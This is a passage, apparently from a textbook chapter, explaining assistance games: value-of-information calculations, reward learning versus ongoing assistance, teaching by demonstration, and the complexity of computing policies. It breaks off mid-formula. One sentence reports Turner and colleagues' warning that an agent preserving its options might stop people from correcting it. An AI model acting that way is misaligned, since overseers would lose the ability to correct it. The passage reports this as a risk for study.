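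A designer who uses an assistance game no longer has to choose one reward function, but still has to choose Θ, the prior, and a model of the person. Fern and colleagues say their framework puts the "burden on the developer" to provide models of the task and the person, or a way to learn them. Learning them also requires assumptions; their own method, for example, starts by giving higher probability to policies that are closer to optimal.

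The Minecraft study shows how much a designer has to decide. Each θ is a complete plan of a structure on a small grid, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The prior comes from an existing dataset of houses. The reward function adds 1 point for each correct block placement or removal and subtracts 1 for each incorrect one.

To choose a model of the person, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight candidates. Real players had completed 80% of a house after ten minutes. Two models that only tried to maximise reward had completed 99% and 100% by then, but predicted people's next actions poorly. Three models that imitated the recordings predicted people much better but built too slowly, completing between 30% and 41%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which had completed 75%.

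Nobody had to tell the resulting assistant which house a player wanted, as a fixed reward function would have required. But the researchers still had to decide what counts as a house, which houses are likely, how much each block matters and how people build. No θ in this game can express a player's preference for building the roof themselves, because the reward is the same whoever places the blocks.

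## Why learning preferences and acting on them are coupled

An assistance game treats learning and acting as one problem because each depends on the other. The assistant's actions affect what it can learn. If it cooks dinner before the person gets home, it will never see which ingredients they would have taken out of the fridge. What it expects to learn also affects what it should do now. If the person will be home in ten minutes, the assistant can chop the onions that every likely dish needs and wait until then to choose the dish. If they will be back only in time to eat, it has to cook its best guess at what they want.

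An assistant has to judge an action by what it reveals about the person's preferences as well as by what it achieves. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) point out in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* that an assistant's advice can reveal a lot about the person receiving it if different people would react to it very differently, but reveals nothing if everyone would react in the same way.

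### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard formula for what an observation is worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to an assistant with a belief b over θ. Let R(a; θ) be the reward for action a. If the assistant acts at once, the most it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × R(a; θ)

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. Now suppose it can first make an observation, such as hearing the answer to a question. After result y, Bayes' rule gives it a new belief b_y, and it picks the best action for that belief. The value of information is the average of these later payoffs minus what the assistant could have expected without the observation:

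VOI = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

If asking a question reduces utility by c, asking it is worthwhile when its value of information (VOI) is greater than c. An assistant with several possible questions can ask the one with the highest VOI − c, update its belief, and repeat until no question is worth asking.

If an agent is certain of its reward function, as in the earlier coffee example, no evidence can change its belief. Then b_y equals b for every result y, so the two terms cancel and the VOI of any evidence about θ is zero.

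An uncertain assistant may also gain nothing from an observation. If the same action would be best after every possible result, VOI is zero, however much the observation changes the assistant's belief. For example, an assistant booking a hotel learns something when the person ranks two fully booked hotels, but cannot use it. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, point out that often only a small amount of information about a user's preferences matters to the decision. They therefore prefer VOI to methods that choose whichever question reduces uncertainty most. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) bases a test of AI agents on the same distinction and uses a program to calculate how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

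### Tea or coffee

Suppose an assistant believes that a person wants tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3. Serving the right drink scores 10 and serving the wrong one scores −10. Asking the person first subtracts 1 from the score, and the person answers truthfully.

An assistant whose reward function is fixed as "tea" makes tea and earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. An assistant that asks first always makes the right drink and earns 10 − 1 = 9. The question's value of information (VOI) is 10 − 4 = 6, well above the 1 deducted for asking.

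Asking stops being worthwhile once the assistant is confident enough. If the likelier drink has probability p, making it at once earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This is less than 9 whenever p is below 0.95. More generally, if the right drink is worth L and the wrong one −L, a question that costs c pays when

p < 1 − c / (2L)

If the penalty for asking a question stays at 1, the threshold rises to 0.995 when L is 100. When L is 1, it falls to 0.5, so asking is never worthwhile.

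A fixed rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%" therefore cannot suit every decision. Dong and colleagues tested this with language models that had to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose an illness, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, choosing questions by value of information (VOI) scored 14.14, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Across all tasks and penalties, the VOI method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

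The tea and coffee assistant can do better still by starting work before it asks. Both drinks need hot water, so it can put the kettle on straight away. While the water heats, the person reaches for a cup. Whichever drink they want, with probability 0.8 they take a cup that shows which one it is. Otherwise they take a plain mug, and the assistant's belief stays at 0.7. Suppose that boiling the water and watching the person have no drawbacks.

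| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Makes tea at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 | 4 |
| Boils water, watches, then makes the likelier drink | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 | 8.8 |
| Asks at once | 10 − 1 | 9 |
| Boils water, watches, and asks only if still unsure | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 | 9.8 |

Under the best policy, the assistant avoids asking the question four times out of five. To find this policy, it has to plan for evidence it does not yet have. If it ignored the cup it was about to see, it would compare 4 with 9 and ask at once. If it had already made the tea, it would see the cup too late for it to help.

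The result also depends on what kind of evidence the cup provides. Suppose there are no plain mugs, and the person takes the cup that matches their drink four times out of five and the other cup otherwise. A teacup then raises the probability of tea to about 0.90, and a coffee cup raises the probability of coffee to about 0.63. Both are below 0.95, so the assistant should ask either way, and it earns 9, the same as if it had not watched. The value of an observation also depends on what else the assistant can do. If it could not ask, watching the cup would raise its expected reward from 4 to 6.

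Observations can also be worthless one at a time but useful together. Suppose the assistant cannot ask but can glance at what the person is doing, and each glance independently points to the right drink with probability 0.6. Tea is still slightly more likely after two glances that point to coffee, so one or two glances cannot change the decision. Three that all point to coffee would change it, and a set of three glances is worth 0.4. An assistant that valued only one glance at a time would never take the first. Vendrov and colleagues note that finding the best sequence of questions requires solving a POMDP, so they follow the common practice of choosing one question at a time.

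### Acting now on preferences that will become clear later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an assistance game in which the assistant can do nothing to learn about θ. The person reveals the whole reward function at a random time, which the assistant's actions do not affect. In one example, the staff of an empty restaurant expect customers but do not know what the next one will order, so they prepare for a range of likely orders.

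Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant's expected reward in this game has two parts: the reward it collects before the reveal, and how well it could do afterward from the state it has reached. Both are averaged over the reward functions the assistant considers possible. A good policy may therefore give up some reward before the reveal to reach a state from which it can satisfy many different preferences.

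In the kitchen, suppose the assistant cannot ask about drinks, but each minute there is a probability p that the person will announce which one they want. Each minute of delay reduces the value of a drink by 10%. Making tea now earns 4. Waiting for the announcement and then making the right drink earns

10 × 0.9p / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − p))

This is 8.2 if p is 0.5, 4.7 if p is 0.1, and 3.1 if p is 0.05. The assistant should wait if p is above about 0.07 and make tea otherwise. Its belief about what the person wants is the same in every case, and only its chance of learning more differs.

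Keeping options open is not always good for the person. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing a world with people might protect its own options by preventing those people from correcting it.

### Reward learning as a restricted form of assistance

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, puts reward learning and assistance into one formal model. As in the hidden-goal model, the person's policy is given, and the problem is to work out what the assistant should do.

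In this model, reward learning is an assistance problem with two restrictions. The first is that the person can only communicate, for example by answering questions, and cannot otherwise change the world. The second is that the assistant must ask all its questions before it starts acting, and then acts without further feedback. Shah and colleagues prove that any reward-learning problem of this kind can be rewritten as an assistance problem with these restrictions, and vice versa.

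The best unrestricted assistant does at least as well as the best two-stage one, because it could always choose to ask everything first and act afterwards. This holds for optimal policies with a correct model of the person, but an approximate unrestricted policy may not do better than a two-stage one.

Shah and colleagues use small simulated kitchens to show what the restrictions rule out. In one, the assistant has to bake a pie but does not know whether the person would like apple, blueberry or cherry. The person is out at first, and interrupting them while they are away carries a large penalty. The assistant makes the dough, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when the person returns. If they will return too late for that, it bakes an apple pie, the most likely favourite. A two-stage system cannot follow this plan because the plan requires acting, then learning, then acting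 again.

In another kitchen, the assistant knows that the person wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms. It does not know whether the person would want those apples in the compost or in the trash, and it asks only if it finds worms. A two-stage system would have to ask before picking up any apples, even though the answer would probably not matter, or act without knowing.

Both assistants choose when to ask as well as what to ask. The right moment can also depend on what the person is doing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking mid-task as a value-of-information problem. It cites research by Adamczyk and Bailey showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work.

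In a third kitchen example, the assistant asks no questions. The person wants either cake or cherry pie, and the assistant has to work out which from what they pick up. Both recipes use dough, and fetching it first would be quicker, but someone who wants cake picks up the chocolate first to let the assistant know. The assistant then helps with the cake in the same session, without a separate period of demonstrations.

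Shah and colleagues built these kitchens to show that such behaviour can be optimal, so the kitchens are not evidence of how often it would help in practice. Some evidence suggests that training can produce this behaviour without anyone programming it in. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) describes two simulated agents trained together, a principal that knew which shape of object to collect and an assistant that did not. The assistant learned to infer the shape from the principal's movements, and sometimes from its lack of movement. By the end of training, the assistant's own actions earned nearly all of the reward. In an experiment that hid more of the world from the assistant, it also learned to take actions that gathered information.

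### When learning and acting separate

Learning and acting are no longer coupled once the assistant can get no more evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for an apprenticeship, in which the person and the assistant first take turns acting and the assistant then works alone. Once it works alone, its best policy is to maximise reward for the mean value of θ under its belief.

The reason is that nothing the assistant sees in that phase depends on θ. Any policy it follows will therefore lead to the same states and actions, with the same probabilities, whatever the person wants. Its expected reward is

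Σ b(θ) × E[ Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ × R̄(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) × R(s, a; θ) is the average reward function. The right-hand side is an ordinary planning problem with a known reward, so the assistant can finish learning, compute R̄ and optimise it. If the reward is linear in θ, then R̄ is simply the reward function for the mean θ. If not, the assistant has to average the rewards themselves.

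In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then an assistant can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples, as they would whenever θ is below 1/3. The assistant now believes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. On average, 90 staples are worth 75, the mixed batch is worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15. The assistant therefore makes staples, just as it would if it were certain that θ was 1/6.

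Turner and colleagues find that in the delayed-reveal game, too, the assistant cannot do better than maximise the average reward as the expected wait for the reveal grows without bound.

Learning and acting can also be partly separated when evidence keeps arriving whatever the assistant does. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), a person steers a robot, which infers their goal from the steering and helps them reach it. The robot plans as if all its uncertainty will disappear at the next step whatever it does, so it never acts just to gather information. This works well enough when the person gives input continuously. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), an earlier version of the work, adds that treating the person as an oracle to be questioned would probably frustrate them.

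The same shortcut could fail badly in the tea and coffee example. If waiting did little harm, an assistant that always expected to know the drink a moment later would boil the water and watch which cup the person took. If the person took a plain mug, the assistant would keep waiting for evidence that never came, when it could have asked. Even where the shortcut works, it removes only one of the two dependencies. The robot does not have to act in order to learn, but what it expects to learn still affects what it should do now.

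### How much a two-stage system loses

A two-stage system that asks good questions may gain nearly as much as an assistant that keeps learning. In the tea and coffee example, most of the improvement over guessing comes from asking at all. Asking at once earns 9, and the best policy earns only 0.8 more.

However, choosing good questions already requires some planning about what to do with the answers. The VOI formula contains V(b), the value of the best action, so a system must consider its later decisions to use it. Vendrov and colleagues describe a result by Viappiani and Boutilier that links questions directly to recommendations. For any question that asks a person which of several items they prefer, a system can work out what it would recommend after each possible answer. If people answer without error, a question comparing those recommendations is worth at least as much as the original.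 *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) likewise treats asking about preferences and making the decision as a single process, since learning someone's preferences completely takes a lot of effort and is usually unnecessary.

Even with ideal questions, a two-stage system must choose what to ask before it knows which questions will matter. Suppose a task could raise ten separate problems like the wormy apples, each with probability 0.1. If a problem arises, knowing what the person wants adds 6 to the payoff, and each question subtracts 1. Asking about a problem in advance adds only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on average, which is less than the 1 it subtracts, so a two-stage system should ask nothing. An assistant that can ask when a problem arises gains 10 × 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 5 on average. If each problem had probability 0.9 instead, the two-stage system would gain 44 on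 average and the assistant that asks as problems arise would gain 45. A two-stage system therefore loses least when the designer can predict which questions the task will raise.

Committing too early also loses reward when the evidence is noisy. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) consider a company choosing between two website layouts. It can test both for a while and then keep the one that looks better, or it can remain free to switch throughout. They measure regret, the expected reward lost compared with always using the better layout. Over many rounds, the best strategy that tests and then commits has twice the regret of the best strategy that never has to commit, even if the company can use the results so far to decide when to stop testing. If the company knows how far apart the layouts are but fixes the length of the test in advance, its regret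 is eight times the best achievable.

The loss can still be small. When the company does not know the difference Δ between the layouts, regret grows roughly as 4 log(T)/Δ with commitment and 2 log(T)/Δ without it, where T is the number of rounds. For Δ = 1 and T = 1,000, these terms are about 28 and 14, or 0.028 and 0.014 per round, and the loss per round shrinks as T grows. The company also sees a reward after every choice, whereas an assistant in the 2016 game cannot use rewards as evidence.

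De Peuter and Kaski compared two-stage and continuing assistance more directly, using simulated people whose preferences and biases the assistant had to infer. In one task, the person plans a day trip from 100 possible sights. One two-stage system asked the person to compare possible trips, choosing the comparisons with the highest expected information gain, and then planned the trip alone. An assistant that could both give advice and change the plan itself did significantly better than this system and the other alternatives from the eighth interaction onwards. A two-stage system that chose its questions by value of information instead might have come closer to the assistant's performance.

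In the other task, the person manages stocks of three products for 50 rounds and tends to expect too much or too little demand.

| Kind of assistance | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Takes over, but hands control back when unsure | 163.1 |
| Watches the person, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Gives advice and sometimes acts itself | 175.0 |
| Only gives advice | 185.5 |
| Takes over, already knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

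The assistant that handed control back when unsure represents the approaches of Shah and colleagues and of the 2016 paper. It kept learning while it acted, but did no better than the assistant that watched first and then took over. The difference of 2.5 points is small compared with standard errors of about 9. The comparison also slightly favours the two-stage assistant, because De Peuter and Kaski report only its best result from several possible switching points. Their assistants plan approximately, so the result is compatible with the guarantee for optimal policies.

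The assistant that only gave advice came close to the one that knew the true reward function. It too kept learning throughout, but the person made every decision and could ignore a bad suggestion. In the day-trip task, De Peuter and Kaski found that better inference about the person had too small an effect to explain the advantage of advice, and they attribute more of it to this protection against mistakes. The protection takes up the person's time. When the simulated person could make only a few of the stock decisions, the best assistant acted on its prior from the start and did not consult them.

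## How people teach an assistant that is learning from them

An assistant that is still learning has to weigh what each action reveals against what it achieves, and so does the person teaching it. If the person knows that the assistant is watching and will later act on what it sees, they may do better to accept a slightly worse result now to make their preferences clearer.

### The paperclips and staples game

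Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with the paperclips and staples game from the previous section. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips, and the assistant then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The payoff is the total value of everything they make.

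If the assistant's belief about θ has mean m, then 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m) on average, 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and the mixed batch is worth 50. The assistant should therefore make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and the mixed batch in between.

Suppose first that the person makes whatever is worth most on their own turn, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an expert demonstration. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is always worth 1. An expert therefore makes staples when θ is below 1/2 and paperclips when it is above 1/2, and has a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2. (The cut-off of 1/3 in the previous section came from a different policy, chosen for illustration.) An assistant that expects an expert and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, and makes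 90 staples. If it saw one of each, it would conclude that θ is 1/2 and make the mixed batch.

A person with θ = 0.49 likes staples slightly more. If they act as an expert, they make two staples, worth 1.02, and the assistant follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the assistant then makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

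For any θ, the person can compare three totals:

- Two staples lead to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ).
- One of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51.
- Two paperclips lead to 2θ + 90θ = 92θ.

The balanced choice is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). It is therefore the best choice for any θ between those values, but an expert would almost never make it.

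An assistant that works out what the person is doing infers from two staples that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and from one of each that θ is near 1/2. The same batches are still best, so the assistant has no reason to change its responses, and each player's policy is a best response to the other's.

| Situation | Calculation | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant learns nothing | 1.5 + 50 | 51.5 |
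| The person gives an expert demonstration | 92 × 3/4 | 69.00 |
| The person teaches | (82/92) × 71.5 + (10/92) × 51 | 69.27 |
| The assistant knows θ from the start | 1.5 + 67.78 | 69.28 |

Teaching adds only 0.27 to the average payoff, or about 0.4%. Nearly all the benefit of watching the person comes from seeing an ordinary expert demonstration. But the gain from teaching goes entirely to the 11% of people whose θ is near the middle, who gain 2.5 each on average. Teaching leaves room for only about 0.006 of further improvement, almost all of which is what people near the middle give up on their own turn by making one of each.

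In Theorem 3 of their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some apprenticeship games, if the assistant responds optimally to expert demonstrations, the person's best response is not to give an expert demonstration. The theorem doesn't establish how common such games are or how much teaching helps. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in whatever way teaches fastest, even if the software assumes they are just doing the task.

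### Teaching on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger simulated task. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. The robot is then placed on a random square and acts alone. The reward on each square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and θ is the list of weights. Each feature is strongest around a known point. The robot uses a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that treats the person as noisily optimal.

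Computing the person's exact best response would take too long, so the simulated teacher chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the path, and φ_θ is the sum the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ. The first term is the reward for the path. The second penalises paths that would mislead the robot about θ, and η scales that penalty.

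In one example, the grid has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the reward is highest but little else. The teacher visits both, so the robot estimates the whole reward function much more accurately.

The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration for each of 500 random values of θ. Regret here is the reward the robot loses by optimising its estimate of θ instead of the true value. Instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret than expert ones, with both 3 and 10 features. They also did better on two measures of how close the inferred reward was to the true one, by a larger margin with 3 features, perhaps because fewer weights are easier to teach.

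Regret also depended on how close to optimal the robot expected the person to be, and was lowest when the robot expected some mistakes but not random behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between values of θ that have the same optimal path, and there are many of these, so the person has no way to tell it which is right. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, which real users seldom do.

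### How real people demonstrate

People change their behaviour when they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked sixty people to move around a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. The players knew which colours were safe. Half played only for points. The other half were also told that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

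The players just doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. The two groups did not differ in points won. An ordinary IRL algorithm, which did not account for teaching, still recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing group than from the doing group.

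In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) played these recordings to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Watching someone who had been teaching multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Telling the observer that the player was trying to teach had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 1.14, which was only just statistically significant.

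### Reasoning level by level

An assistant can interpret a person's actions differently if it knows the person may be teaching it. Researchers call the person's teaching "pedagogic" and the assistant's interpretation "pragmatic", by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose particular words.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a simple example. A robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but is unsure about the grass, and it watches a person walk to a destination. Suppose a route over the grass is as good as one along the pavement if grass is allowed, and the robot starts at 50% for each possibility. The reasoning then builds up in four levels:

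1. A person who ignores the robot picks either route at random if grass is allowed, and takes the pavement if it is not.
2. A literal assistant expects this behaviour. If it sees the person on the grass, it is certain that grass is allowed. If it sees them on the pavement, its probability that grass is forbidden rises from 1/2 to 2/3.
3. A person who teaches anticipates the literal assistant's conclusions. If grass is allowed, they always walk on it, because taking the pavement would point the assistant the wrong way.
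4. A pragmatic assistant expects this teaching. If it sees the person on the pavement, it is certain that grass is forbidden, since a teacher would otherwise have used the grass.

The levels could continue, with a person who anticipates the pragmatic assistant, and so on. Fisac and colleagues avoid the endless climb by looking for a fixed point, where the person's way of choosing actions and the assistant's way of interpreting them already fit each other. They model the person as Boltzmann-rational:

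π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Q is the total reward the team can expect if the person takes action a_H while the assistant, with belief b, takes action a_R. It includes the effect of a_H on the assistant's next belief. The assistant uses this same policy to update its belief by Bayes' rule. Q and the assistant's interpretation of actions therefore depend on each other, so Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

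The person still gets no reward for teaching itself, so they choose an informative action only if a better-informed assistant will be more useful. They also need to know what the assistant currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that people can estimate this from the assistant's behaviour, and treat errors in these estimates as part of the noise in people's choices.

They tested the solution in a simulated kitchen with four recipes, where the person and the assistant succeed only if they cook the recipe the person wants. The table compares it with standard IRL, in which the person ignores the assistant's inferences and the assistant assumes that the person does so.

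| How reliably the person chooses | Success with standard IRL | Success with teaching and pragmatic inference |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These gains are far larger than those in the paperclips game. But both players were changed at once, so the table does not separate the effect of teaching from that of pragmatic interpretation. The simulated people also behaved exactly as the assistant's model predicted.

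### When a literal assistant cannot be steered

Lazarski and Fisac show that a literal assistant can leave the person with no way to get what they want. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and have already stacked one block on another. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block, and then the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

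Suppose the person wants the low shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability b, and places their block at the side. A literal assistant reasons that someone who wanted the low shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, its probability for the low shape becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the person never makes mistakes. If b is below 1/3, the limit is below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. With b = 0.2, for example, its probability for the low shape rises only to 0.33. Placing the third block on top doesn't help the person either, because the robot then becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it by adding the missing side block.

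A pragmatic robot infers the correct shape. Someone trying to teach it the tall shape would put the block on top, which leaves no doubt. The robot therefore concludes that a block at the side means the low shape, and adds another block at the side.

If a literal assistant would build the tall shape whatever the person did, a person who wants the low shape seems to have no reason to prefer the side. Lazarski and Fisac fill this gap in the argument by having the teacher imagine a literal assistant that chooses better responses more often, but not always. With b = 0.2 and the imagined assistant's β set to 1, a block at the side is worth 0.68 to someone who wants the low shape, and a block on top is worth −0.24. For someone who wants the tall shape, the side is worth 1.32 and the top 1.76. The two people have different best actions, so the assistant can tell from the action which shape the person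 wants.

Lazarski and Fisac's theorem gives two conditions under which one round of such reasoning solves the whole game. First, no action can be among the teacher's best for more than one goal. Second, after any of these best actions, the team must still be able to get as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. If both conditions hold, the teaching person and the pragmatic assistant form an optimal pair as both approach perfect rationality.

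The blocks task satisfies both conditions, but many tasks will not. The paperclips game fails the second, because a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to signal their preference. If one action is best for several goals, the assistant can rule out some goals but can't tell which of the rest the person has. Lazarski and Fisac leave that case to future work.

The result also depends on the person acting on small differences in value. In the example with b = 0.2, if the pragmatic assistant assumes that the person's β is 1.4, as in the coffee example, it gives the low shape a probability of 0.36 after a block at the side and still builds the tall one. If it assumes a β of 5, the probability is 0.71 and it builds the right shape. The pragmatic assistant no longer faces the ceiling, but if it expects fairly noisy behaviour, it may still need to see more than one action before it switches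 to the right shape.

### The risk of assuming a teacher

A pragmatic assistant draws strong conclusions from what a person did not do, and these may be wrong if the person was not teaching. Milli and Dragan argue that it is therefore safer to assume people are just doing the task.

To see the risk, suppose the robot in the grass example must now either cross the lawn or go round it. Crossing scores 10 if grass is allowed and −10 if it is not, and going round scores 0. The robot can also ask the person first, at a penalty of 1. After seeing someone take the pavement, a literal robot is still unsure enough to ask, while a pragmatic one is certain that grass is not allowed and goes round without asking.

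| Person | Assistant | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Pragmatic | 5 |
| Teaches | Literal | 4.5 |
| Just does the task | Literal | 4.25 |
| Just does the task | Pragmatic | 2.5 |

A literal assistant, which takes a person's actions at face value, asks some unnecessary questions when the person is trying to teach it. A pragmatic assistant, which assumes the person is teaching, loses much more when that assumption is wrong, because it fails to ask necessary questions.

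Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, with ties possible, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic assistant is the best response to a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as the literal assistant does. By definition, a teacher does at least as well with the literal assistant as a person who ignores it does. The literal assistant is the best response to a person who ignores it, so the pragmatic assistant can't do better than the literal one with that person.

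This ranking does not settle which assistant to build, because the two mismatched pairs involve different people, and a designer has to choose an assistant without choosing who will use it. The better choice depends on how people behave. In the lawn example, the pragmatic assistant gains 0.5 with each person who teaches and loses 1.75 with each person who doesn't, so it is better only if more than 7/9 of people teach. With other payoffs, the gain could be larger than the loss and the threshold much lower.

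Milli and Dragan applied both kinds of inference to the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment and measured how often each picked the correct reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, pragmatic inference on people who were just doing the task was significantly less accurate than literal inference on people who were teaching. More surprisingly, literal inference was also slightly more accurate than pragmatic inference on the people who were teaching, although that difference was not significant. On this evidence, a designer has no reason to choose the pragmatic assistant, even for users who have been asked to teach.

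One reason for the pragmatic assistant's poor results with real people is that people asked to teach do not always do so in the way the model predicts. The model of ordinary task behaviour was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% of people taught, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But the pragmatic assistant was still more accurate than the literal one in that simulation, so the presence of people who don't teach cannot fully explain its poor results. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the teaching model in ways the study did not identify, and that these departures affect literal inference less.

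A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' moves far better than a model of either kind alone, but the pragmatic assistant using it inferred their rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example that has two possible goals and three actions. Action 1 occurs only with the first goal and action 3 only with the second, so either one identifies the goal, even if the model predicts its frequency badly. Action 2 occurs with both goals, so the assistant has to infer the goal from its relative frequency under each. A model can therefore predict behaviour well overall and still mislead the assistant about action 2.

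The coloured-tile experiment used one small task, and the result concerns one model of teaching. Human observers in the 2018 study did slightly better when told they were watching a teacher, and Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in that benefit whether or not the person recorded was actually teaching. People may interpret teaching more flexibly than the pragmatic assistant did.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that people's control over the outcome matters as well as accuracy. They argue that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do, whether or not its model of them is right. A literal assistant can be so confident in its prior that nothing the person does will change its course.

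Their block-building game supports both sides. Suppose the prior is accurate and one person in five wants the low shape. If people just do the task, the literal assistant earns 1.6 on average, because it builds the tall shape for everyone and is right four times out of five. A fully confident pragmatic assistant earns 1.2, because it misreads the half of tall-shape people who happen to start at the side. If people teach, the pragmatic assistant earns 2 and the literal one still earns 1.6. So the pragmatic assistant does better on average if more than half of people teach.

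The averages don't show which people do badly with each assistant. With the literal assistant, someone who wants the low shape can never get it. With the pragmatic assistant, everyone can get the shape they want, but those who want the tall one have to know to put their block on top. If the prior is wrong and most people want the low shape, the literal assistant will fail most of them whatever they do. Milli and Dragan suggest building assistants that are easier to teach. They think simpler assistants might be better because people could more easily predict what the assistant will learn from them.

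## How an assistant's policy is computed

The examples so far were small enough to solve by comparing a few totals. A useful assistant has to choose among far more actions, over many rounds, for a person who might want any of a huge number of things. The computation required grows so fast that exact solutions soon become impossible.

### Why the game is hard to solve

The difficulty of a planning problem depends largely on what each agent can see. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how much harder planning becomes when cooperating agents see different things. The table compares their result with earlier ones for a single agent. All three results cover tasks with fewer rounds than states.

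| Who plans | Complexity class | What this means for computation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | Polynomial time is enough |
| One agent that sees part of the state (a POMDP) | PSPACE-complete | Probably no polynomial-time algorithm; exact methods take exponential time |
| Two or more agents that see different things | NEXP-complete | Certainly no polynomial-time algorithm; most likely doubly exponential time |

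A NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. To prove the result, Bernstein and colleagues turn a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles can cover an n × n floor so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the game, each of two agents privately learns the position of one square, one binary digit at a time, and then names a tile for it. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole floor. The game lasts 4 log₂ n rounds, so 40 rounds are enough for a puzzle with more than a million squares.

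*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of cooperative problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P. The assistance game is easier than the general case because θ is its only private information, which lets an imaginary coordinator treat the game as a POMDP.

But each of the coordinator's instructions includes a whole map from θ to the person's actions, so in each round it has

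|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

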